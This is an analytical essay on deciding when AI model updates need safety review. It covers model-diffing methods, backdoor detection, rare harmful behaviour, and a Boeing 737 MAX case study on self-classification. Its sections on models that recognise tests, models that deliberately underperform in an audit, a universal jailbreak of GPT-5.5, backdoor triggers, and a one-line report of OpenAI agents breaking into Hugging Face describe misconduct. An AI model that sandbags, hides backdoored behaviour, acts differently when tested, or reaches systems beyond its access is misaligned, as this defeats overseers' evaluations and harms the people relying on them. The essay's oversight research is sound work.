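The method found changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. When the researchers compared a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice with its original, the method identified the harmful advice, although this difference appeared in only 3.4 percent of the answers.

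Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that compare two models by writing their own prompts and following up on whatever looks unusual. Each agent has up to ten rounds and is told to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The agents rarely reported a difference between identical models. When the researchers planted subtle changes, the agents almost always did better than similar agents that saw only the new model, which supports comparing versions instead of testing each one separately.

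Some of the differences the agents found matter for safety. One agent reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with potentially unsafe requests that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused. The agents were better at finding what had changed than at working out which prompts triggered the new behavior. An evaluator might therefore learn that a model sometimes omits a warning without learning how often users will encounter the problem.

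Both methods failed to detect that researchers had trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 to assume its user is a woman, but they did find real side effects of the training. In Google DeepMind's test, for instance, the fine-tuned model no longer mentioned that it was an AI when it answered safety-critical questions. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption about gender never appeared explicitly in the answers they collected, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it.

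### Comparing the models' internals

A developer, or an auditor with access to the weights, can also compare the two versions' weights directly. The total distance between them is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to harm and is zero after a system prompt update. The direction of the change is more informative. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that keeping only the dominant direction of each weight change could isolate planted behaviours.

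Evaluators can also measure a particular trait. A persona vector, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. If v is the vector for sycophancy, evaluators can run both versions on the same text and calculate

shift = (average new activity − average old activity) · v / ‖v‖.

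A positive shift suggests that the new version has become more sycophantic, even if its answers to the test prompts barely differ. Unlike KL divergence, this measure shows the direction of the change, but evaluators need a separate vector for every trait they want to check.

Crosscoders can find changes without a list of traits. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns a set of features from which it can reconstruct the internal activity of both models. Each feature has a strength in model A and a strength in model B, and its relative strength is

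R = strength in A / (strength in A + strength in B).

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 or 0 means that only one does. Standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because these help reconstruct both models at once. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model. In a simulation where they knew the real differences, this method found more of them but usually raised more false alarms. They consider it worth accepting the extra false alarms in safety audits.

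Their method also works on models with different designs, so a developer could use it on a distilled replacement. They compared a Llama model with a Qwen model and found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's views in Qwen. Strengthening either feature changed that model's answers as expected. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, though nobody has shown that it would have.

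*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports another design that found the planted change in all ten test models, while the next best method found it in six. Somebody still has to interpret the features. Anthropic's researchers found, as reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated ideas, which makes them harder to interpret.

### What narrow fine-tunes leave behind

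In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as giving bad medical advice or believing false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal activity over the first five tokens. They translated that average into related words. They also amplified it and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity to see what the model would write. The baking model produced words such as "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking.

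An agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. In a case of subliminal learning, the method also revealed a preference for cats that the model had picked up from number sequences.

Ordinary updates are harder to interpret with this method. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. The hotfix for garbled dates is narrow enough for the method to work well, but a major update that combines many kinds of training probably is not.

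Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, made some progress on mixed data. They recorded which tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does on ordinary text, including tokens too unlikely to appear in an answer. Their method did better than Minder's at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data. They also tested it on a model that other researchers had given 52 biases and then trained to conceal them. The tokens that model favoured pointed to about a third of the biases, including a belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. This gives an investigator a useful start, but a review threshold that relied on the method could miss most of the changes.

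### Behaviour that changes on one prompt in 100,000

Suppose an update makes a model give dangerous answers to one prompt in 100,000 and changes nothing else. The outcome changes for 0.001 percent of prompts, 5,000 times less than the 5 percent limit in the earlier example of cumulative change. No sensible limit on the average difference would catch this update, but a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

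If a share p of prompts reveals the change, the chance that n random prompts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, evaluators need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

or about 300,000 prompts when p is one in 100,000. A set of 1,000 prompts, the number Kempf and colleagues used, would have a 1 percent chance of including one.

Evaluators must also recognise the dangerous answers, and they can expect only three among 300,000. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will also flag about 300 harmless answers. People could check these in a few days, but not after every small update.

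Targeted tests need far fewer prompts. If evaluators can guess the subject well enough that one prompt in 100 reveals the problem, about 300 prompts are enough to find it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example of a harmful change confined to one subject, in which a model's rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0 to 10.8 percent after a fine-tune. A test set of questions about acute symptoms would show this clearly, but in a general test set where such questions make up 1 percent of the prompts, the overall rate would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

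Comparing probabilities helps when prompts that can produce a bad answer are common but the answer itself is rare. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes a small model that refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a round of training and complied in one attempt out of 100 afterwards. Its method exaggerates the difference between two versions so that such behaviour appears in fewer attempts. Suppose the chance of a harmful first word rises tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000. If evaluators apply that increase four more times, the chance becomes one in ten, and a few dozen attempts will probably reveal the problem. Exaggerating the difference doesn't help if the update changes the model's behaviour only after a trigger phrase that no test prompt contains.

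Internal measures can do better with triggers because fine-tuning sometimes leaves traces that are visible without the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that detected every backdoor in its experiments from the weights alone. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that developers can run after release, which uses the weight changes from fine-tuning to spot unusual activity. It flagged 93 to 100 percent of backdoor uses the first time they occurred, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary test questions.

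These experiments may be easier than real cases. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) warns that backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of its test models' training data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the main directions of the weight change would probably reflect the legitimate part. Access to a model's internals also doesn't always help. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, found that an automated investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model, and that tools which worked well by themselves often failed to improve the investigator's results.

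### Models that recognise a test

Any comparison of answers is valid only if the models behave in tests as they do in use. If a new version can recognise a test, it may behave like the reviewed version during the comparison and differently afterwards. The measured divergence would then be small even if evaluators sent 300,000 prompts.

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real users' requests, where privacy allows, and by giving agents the tools they will have once deployed. They can also compare the two versions' answers during a limited release, although this may expose some users to harm.

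Internal measures may show whether a model has become better at recognising tests. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track how this ability emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A large increase in this ability since the last review should be a reason for a new review, even if every other measure is unchanged, because it makes all behavioural comparisons less reliable.

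Detecting deliberate concealment remains hard even with time and expertise. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

### Setting the cut-off

To choose a cut-off, a developer could collect past updates that have had a full review, measure how far each one moved the model from its reference version, and see how well different values separate the harmful updates from the harmless ones. If q is the share of updates that are harmful, m the share of harmful updates that the rule misses and f the share of harmless updates that it flags, the expected cost per update is

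qmM + (1 − q)fF,

where M and F are again the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The table uses invented error rates and the earlier assumption that M is 99 times F. Costs are in units of F.

| Cut-off | Harmful updates missed | Harmless updates flagged | Cost if 1% are harmful | Cost if 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| High | 60% | 2% | 0.61 | 2.99 |
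| Review everything | 0% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The medium cut-off costs least if 1 percent of updates are harmful, and the low cut-off costs least if 5 percent are. Few developers will know a cut-off's error rates precisely. If a developer has 20 harmful updates on record and a cut-off misses four of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 6 and 44 percent.

Richter and colleagues show how to set reference points for the size of a difference between versions. Changing only Llama 3's sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses words, moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038 on their measure. A version tuned to refuse less differed from the original by 0.076. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks. When they set the tolerance, the largest difference the test allows, at 0.0038, the test flagged all five models every time. As they raised it towards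 0.076, the test flagged them less often. One of the five was more toxic than the version tuned to refuse less, so a developer who ranked the models by the purpose of their fine-tuning would have got the order wrong.

A cut-off may also stop working when the developer changes its training method. In the study of backdoors in weights, the researchers set the cut-off at the highest score of any clean model. Two other clean models, trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5 and 6 percent above it. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms. But for one family of models, the cut-off was based on a single clean model, and the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the cut-off.

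A large divergence may also be an improvement. A successful safety patch should change a model's answers to the requests it targets. Richter and colleagues' test needed only about 100 samples to flag a model that translated much better than Llama 3. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues compared a Gemma model with a further-trained version and found that the new internal features strengthened safety mechanisms, among other things.

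Crossing the cut-off should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic rejection. Where evaluators can score a behaviour, they can set a limit in the harmful direction only, so that refusing more dangerous requests doesn't count against a patch. They still need a measure that counts changes in any direction, to catch those nobody anticipated. An automated agent could first describe such a change, and a person could then decide whether it needs a full review. A new table format probably wouldn't need one, but a change that made the model start complying with unsafe requests would.

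### Blind trials with planted changes

Most of these methods have worked on models whose planted behaviour the researchers already knew. A blind trial would show how well they work as a review threshold. One team would prepare pairs of model versions, and another would decide which pairs need a review without knowing what the first team had done. The second team would have to fix its cut-off in advance.

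Some pairs of model versions should be identical, and others should differ by ordinary updates such as bug fixes, new writing styles and safety improvements. The harmful updates should vary in how often the behaviour appears, from one prompt in 100 to one in 100,000, and in how much of the training data is harmful, from half to a tiny fraction. A few should produce models that behave well whenever they recognise a test. The harmless updates should include some on the same subjects as the harmful ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that its methods would probably flag a model legitimately trained to talk about whales, just as they flag a backdoor about whales.

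AuditBench's 56 models could supply some of the harmful cases, but a trial would need more. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method misses fewer than 5 percent of a given kind of harmful change, the second team would have to test about 60 examples of that kind and catch them all. If it also examined 200 harmless updates and flagged 20, the method's true false-alarm rate would probably be between 6 and 15 percent. The organisers should report misses separately for each level of rarity, because a method that catches every change affecting one prompt in 100 may catch none that affect one in 100,000.

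## Should the developer classify its own changes? The Boeing 737 MAX

The developer of an AI model usually decides whether a change meets the threshold for a new safety review. American aviation has used a similar arrangement for decades, in which aircraft manufacturers classify their own design changes and their employees make many of the safety findings on the government's behalf. Between 2012 and 2017, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used this system to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

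### How US aviation treats a changed design

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* divide changes to an approved design into minor and major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Every other change is major. For a major change, the manufacturer must submit data and show that the change, and the areas it affects, comply with the safety rules. A minor change can be approved by a method the FAA accepts before the manufacturer submits any data. The FAA makes the certificate holder responsible for deciding whether a change is minor or major.

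Safety rules get stricter over the years, so a manufacturer that changes an old design also needs to know which edition of the rules applies. Section 21.101, the changed product rule, normally requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the latest edition. The manufacturer can use an older one if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", that an area is unaffected, or that compliance would be impractical or add nothing material to safety. In judging significance, the FAA must consider the change together with all earlier relevant ones. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If a change is extensive enough, a separate rule, eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, requires the manufacturer to apply for a new certificate.

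The FAA tightened its changed product rule in 2000 because manufacturers were developing fewer new designs and making more changes to old ones, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. Its later guidance (FAA, 2022) has a section on the cumulative effects of successive changes. Unlike several AI developers' rules, aviation's rules already address, on paper, both cumulative change and assumptions that are no longer true.

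In delegated certification, a manufacturer's own staff make safety findings for the regulator. Boeing pays the "authorized representatives" who check its designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf. An international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined how this worked for the MAX. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), states that the FAA delegated a "high percentage" of approvals and findings to Boeing but gives no figure.

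### How MCAS changed before certification

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail.

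Boeing first designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to counter a tendency for the nose to pitch up at low speed. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said a "relatively benign" system had become "much more aggressive". The panel found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments to reflect the changes, and had not properly rechecked its design assumptions. Part of the case for certification therefore described an earlier version of the software.

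MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing nevertheless did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have attracted closer attention from the FAA, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

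The hazard assessment relied on pilots to correct a malfunction. FAA guidance for test flights allows a pilot about one second to notice a fault and three more to react, and Boeing used those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

before the pilot responded, which Boeing expected the pilot to overcome easily. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". At the same rate, a delay that long would more than double the movement. The calculation also covers only one activation, and MCAS could activate again and again.

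The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. It cited NASA research in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the fault.

### What the FAA and the pilots knew

In 2013, Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as part of the speed trim system, an existing function of the 737. One employee warned in an internal email that calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact", and another record mentions costs. One of the authorized representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed with the decision. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this representative told the FAA about it, or that any of the four representatives who knew of the ten-second simulator test told the FAA about the test.

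In 2016, a representative raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about how bad sensor data would affect it. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not make adequate changes, and the representative did not take the concerns to the FAA.

Boeing's draft operating manual for crews described MCAS, but the description disappeared during certification. Most pilots therefore did not know the system existed. The FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of it either and could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

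Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups each received only parts of the information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if the FAA's technical staff had seen the full details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The panel was judging with hindsight, but its view is the best available evidence that Boeing's description of the change affected how much scrutiny the change received.

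### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

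On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling an uncontrolled stabiliser to the flight manual, but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

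Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) were concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessments. The investigators noted that Boeing had taken those assumptions from FAA guidance.

After the first crash, the FAA had a strong reason to examine MCAS and the authority to ground the aircraft, but it required a change to the manual instead. An outside body can also misjudge a risk, even after an accident has drawn its attention to the right system.

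### Concealment, poor communication or weak rules

Investigators agree on most of the events but weigh their causes differently. The House committee's Democratic staff accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The committee's Republicans called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Democratic staff also acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and that the representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent.

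*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, gave more weight to weak guidance and poor communication. The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Limits in those processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash.

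The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It considered the rule effective for separate changes but poor at handling cumulative effects and interactions between systems. The rule covers a change and the areas it affects. For example, the angle-of-attack sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it, so it needed no new assessment, even though the sensor affected MCAS. The panel recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

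Other parts of the rules were vague in ways familiar from AI. The panel noted that key terms such as "substantial", "affect" and "material" were not clearly defined. Guidance on when a changed aircraft needs a new type certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count new software or a new role for the crew as substantial.

Weak rules and concealment probably made each other worse. Loose definitions let Boeing present MCAS as part of an old function, and the FAA's fragmented review made that description hard to challenge. Boeing's own records show that cost and training were among the reasons for the 2013 decision, so vague rules do not fully explain it. But even if Boeing had been completely open, it could have left the sensor out of its analysis and still complied with the rule. An independent classifier might have caught the misleading description, but addressing the omitted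 sensor required a better rule or a classifier willing to look beyond the existing one.

### The 2020 reforms

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, limits the pressure companies can put on delegated staff, and directs the FAA toward reviewing a changed aircraft as a whole.

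The disclosure duty covers aircraft that need added flight-control software to meet the handling regulations. MCAS appears to fit that description, whatever Boeing called it. The duty also covers safety assessments of systems whose failure could be "hazardous or catastrophic". This second trigger is easier to avoid than one based on what a system does, because the manufacturer usually makes the first judgement about how severe a failure would be.

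Reform of the changed product rule has been slow. The FAA chartered an advisory committee in April 2024. The committee reported that December but asked for more time to develop new examples of how to classify design changes. In a July 2026 addendum, it recommended updating the examples (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, 2026). In August 2026, the rule still applied to the change and "areas affected by the change", the wording that had left out the sensor. FAA staff may examine such interactions more carefully in practice, but nearly six years after the act, the rule's text did not require them to.

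In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had taken steps to address undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. But it was not clear that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems there. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations and gave planned completion dates, though that does not show the changes worked.

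### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation point out that a manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any outsider. A large aircraft programme also needs more safety findings than a regulator could make alone. Even with delegation, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists on the MAX, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the design. Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is involved closely enough.

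Aviation's safety record supports them. In the five years before the panel reported, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, accidents had killed one airline passenger in more than ten years.

Critics can reply that this record reflects the whole aviation system, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, so it cannot show how much delegation contributed. They can also point to Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorized representatives, conducted at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but the FAA was relying on these representatives to speak up.

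Staff do not have to be dishonest for self-classification to go wrong. Take the earlier example, in which a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm and the break-even chance of harm is 1 percent. Suppose the manufacturer bears the full cost of delay but only a tenth of the cost of a miss, because passengers and airlines bear the rest. Its own break-even point is then

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9 percent.

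Such a company would release a change with a 5 percent chance of harm and consider the decision reasonable. Boeing did eventually lose heavily, since the MAX was still grounded 18 months after the second crash. But managers with a deadline may give little weight to a loss that might never happen.

An outside classifier can be biased in the other direction. If a regulator takes the full blame for a miss but bears only a tenth of the burden of delay, its break-even point is 0.1 / (0.1 + 99), or about 0.1 percent. It would then order reviews for many changes that did not warrant them. Industry can also pressure regulators. The House committee's staff described FAA managers who overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee staff later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure during the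 MAX's recertification.

### Who classifies changes to AI models

AI developers classify their changes with less outside involvement than Boeing had. Boeing's representatives owed a duty to the FAA, which could reserve any finding for its own staff. The FAA also had to certify the aircraft before it carried passengers. When an AI company decides that an update is immaterial, its employees usually owe no such duty to a regulator, and the company can release the update the same day. Its position is closer to that of Olympus, which decided on its own that its redesigned duodenoscope needed no new clearance.

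GPT-5.5 shows how a change can go without outside review even when outsiders have tested the model. Before its release in April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI then changed its safeguards and said that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, so its results described one that users never got. Unlike the change to MCAS, OpenAI's change was meant to make the system safer, and it may well have done so.

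Outside testers have also needed developers' permission to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its account of an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November. The table combines details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

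| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
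| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks without payment; no published results on internal-only models |

None of these assignments includes deciding which updates need a safety review. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so small changes to a model already on the market may fall outside them. An assessor could find and report a serious problem, but OpenAI would still classify the change.

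The terms also restrict access to the kind of information the FAA lacked about MCAS, much of which was in Boeing's internal emails and known to its employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

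OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

In other ways, the assessors have more freedom than Boeing's representatives did. OpenAI does not employ them. Transluce can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. OpenAI can still withhold information, but Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something.

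*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends going further, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. Continuous access would work much better for classifying changes than a pilot of a few weeks, since updates arrive all year. A developer could give its assessors a running list of every change it had classed as minor, with the reasons, and let them order a review of any entry. This would be similar to the arrangement for American voting systems.

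### Where the comparison fails

Aircraft designs change slowly. Certification of the MAX took almost five years, whereas an AI developer may release several updates in a month. An outside body that took weeks to classify each change would delay nearly every update. But AI developers can run thousands of automatic tests on every version, and they can restore an old version within hours, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A mistaken classification may therefore do less harm than in aviation, provided somebody notices the harm in time and it is reversible.

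The harm from a misclassified change is harder to notice with AI than with aircraft. Two crashes of the same new aircraft in five months led to worldwide scrutiny. If an update makes a model slightly more willing to help with cyberattacks, the harm may be spread across many victims, none of whom knows which version was involved. Errors in self-classification could therefore do more damage before anyone corrected them.

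Engineers can also trace how one part of an aircraft affects another, although Boeing and the FAA failed to do so with the sensor. A fine-tune's side effects are much harder to predict, so the developer's expertise, which is the best argument for delegation in aviation, is a weaker reason to let an AI developer classify its own fine-tunes. Delegation is easier to justify for changes around the model, such as new tools, because the engineers know how the parts connect.

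The closest parallel among the four test cases is the system prompt update that tells an agent to finish tasks without asking for confirmation. Boeing assumed in its analysis of MCAS that pilots would correct the system's errors, and the agent's safety justification may depend on users doing the same. A developer could record the update as a routine edit to the prompt, much as Boeing described MCAS as part of speed trim. An outside classifier would probably accept that label unless they also saw the text of the new instruction and the assumption it invalidated.

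### Testing whether outsiders classify better

The MAX cannot show which system works better on average, because it is a single failure that investigators studied because it was a disaster. Nobody has given the same scrutiny to the many changes that delegated staff classified correctly.

Researchers could make a fairer comparison using aviation's own records, by checking how often safety defects later emerged in systems approved by delegated staff and in those the FAA examined itself. The systems would need to be of similar risk, because the FAA should be keeping the most dangerous ones for its own engineers. The files on voting systems may be even more useful, because the manufacturer and the laboratory both give an opinion on the same change. Researchers could count how often the two disagreed and check what happened afterwards.

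Several AI developers could take part in a trial. For each update, the developer and an outside assessor would decide whether it needed a review, using the same information and without seeing each other's answer. Evaluators who knew neither decision would then fully review every update on which the two disagreed. They would also review a random sample of the rest, because otherwise nobody would find harmful updates that both had let through.

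Suppose the assessor and the developer disagreed on 15 updates that turned out to be harmful, and the assessor had flagged 12 of them and the developer the other three. If both were equally good at spotting harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. The organisers would also need to count the harmless updates that each side flagged, since an assessor could catch every harmful one by flagging everything.

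The trial should vary what the assessor sees. Some assessors would get only the developer's summary of a change, and others would also get the changed files, test results and access to the engineers. If only those with full access classified changes better than the developer did, the MAX's lesson about information would apply to AI as well. Companies might also classify more carefully during a trial because they knew someone was checking. If so, random checks of self-classified changes would be a cheap alternative to having an outsider classify them all.

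## What should happen when a patch cannot wait for review?

If a deployed model is doing harm, reviewing a patch before release leaves the faulty version in service while the review takes place. IT departments and regulators let some urgent changes skip part of the usual process, often on condition that someone completes the skipped steps later. For AI models, the best first step is usually to restore the last reviewed version or switch off the affected feature. If neither would stop the harm, it makes sense to release an unreviewed patch, as long as a review follows soon after.

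### Emergency changes in ordinary IT management

Many IT departments follow ITIL, a set of practices for running IT services. Under ITIL, a board of senior staff normally approves changes in advance, and a smaller emergency board handles the urgent ones. InvGate's *Emergency Change Management Process* defines an emergency change as one whose delay could cause serious harm, such as a major disruption or a security exposure.

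The University of Central Florida (UCF) IT's *Change Management Policy Procedure* (2017) defines the emergency board as at least two members of the main board and the person responsible for carrying out the change. UCF IT's *ECAB Operating Procedures* (2023) gives votes to several IT directors and the chief information security officer. A change manager must approve each proposal before the board sees it, so an engineer cannot invoke the procedure alone.

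In the process that the software company BMC describes, the board first decides whether the change is a real emergency. If it is, engineers start building the change and, if time allows, plan how to undo it. The board and the change manager then decide case by case whether to test the change or release it immediately, so even basic tests may not happen.

The remaining work comes after the release. Under the University of Adelaide's *Emergency Change Management Process*, staff do a final review of each emergency change, which can lead to a more thorough one. Under Micro Focus' *Emergency Change (process ST 2.4)*, staff undo an unsuccessful change and can close the case only after a review.

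Critics doubt that emergency boards add much. According to ITSM.tools' *Emergency Changes*, the boards' approval was often a "rubber stamp" that helped protect change managers from blame.

### The case for speed and the case against it

An example shows when deploying a patch before review is worth the risk. Suppose a newly published jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day, and reviewing the patch takes five days. The patch stops the jailbreak but has a 10 percent chance of introducing a new fault, which would do 30 units of harm a day until somebody found it. The review would find any such fault. The developer could also restore an older version that resists the jailbreak, but users would lose features, which does 2 units of harm a day.

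| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the faulty version until the review ends | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Release the patch now and finish the review in five days | 0.1 × 30 × 5 = 15 |
| Release the patch now and find any new fault after 60 days | 0.1 × 30 × 60 = 180 |
| Restore the older version until the review ends | 5 × 2 = 10 |

Releasing the patch immediately is better than waiting for review if somebody finds any new fault within about 17 days. Without a later review, releasing it immediately becomes the worst choice. The team may skip that review because it has little reason to examine the fix once the original problem is gone.

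Opponents of hurried patches also argue that such patches are more likely to be wrong. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries a large share of web traffic, gives an example from 5 December 2025. Its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool did not support this change, so they switched the tool off through a separate system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and sites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning errors. Undoing the second change ended the outage after 25 minutes.

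A security measure had caused a similar outage at Cloudflare less than three weeks earlier. The company had planned safeguards after that outage but hadn't finished installing them. These cases don't show how often hurried patches fail, because companies rarely publish detailed accounts of those that worked.

### CrowdStrike's fast route for updates

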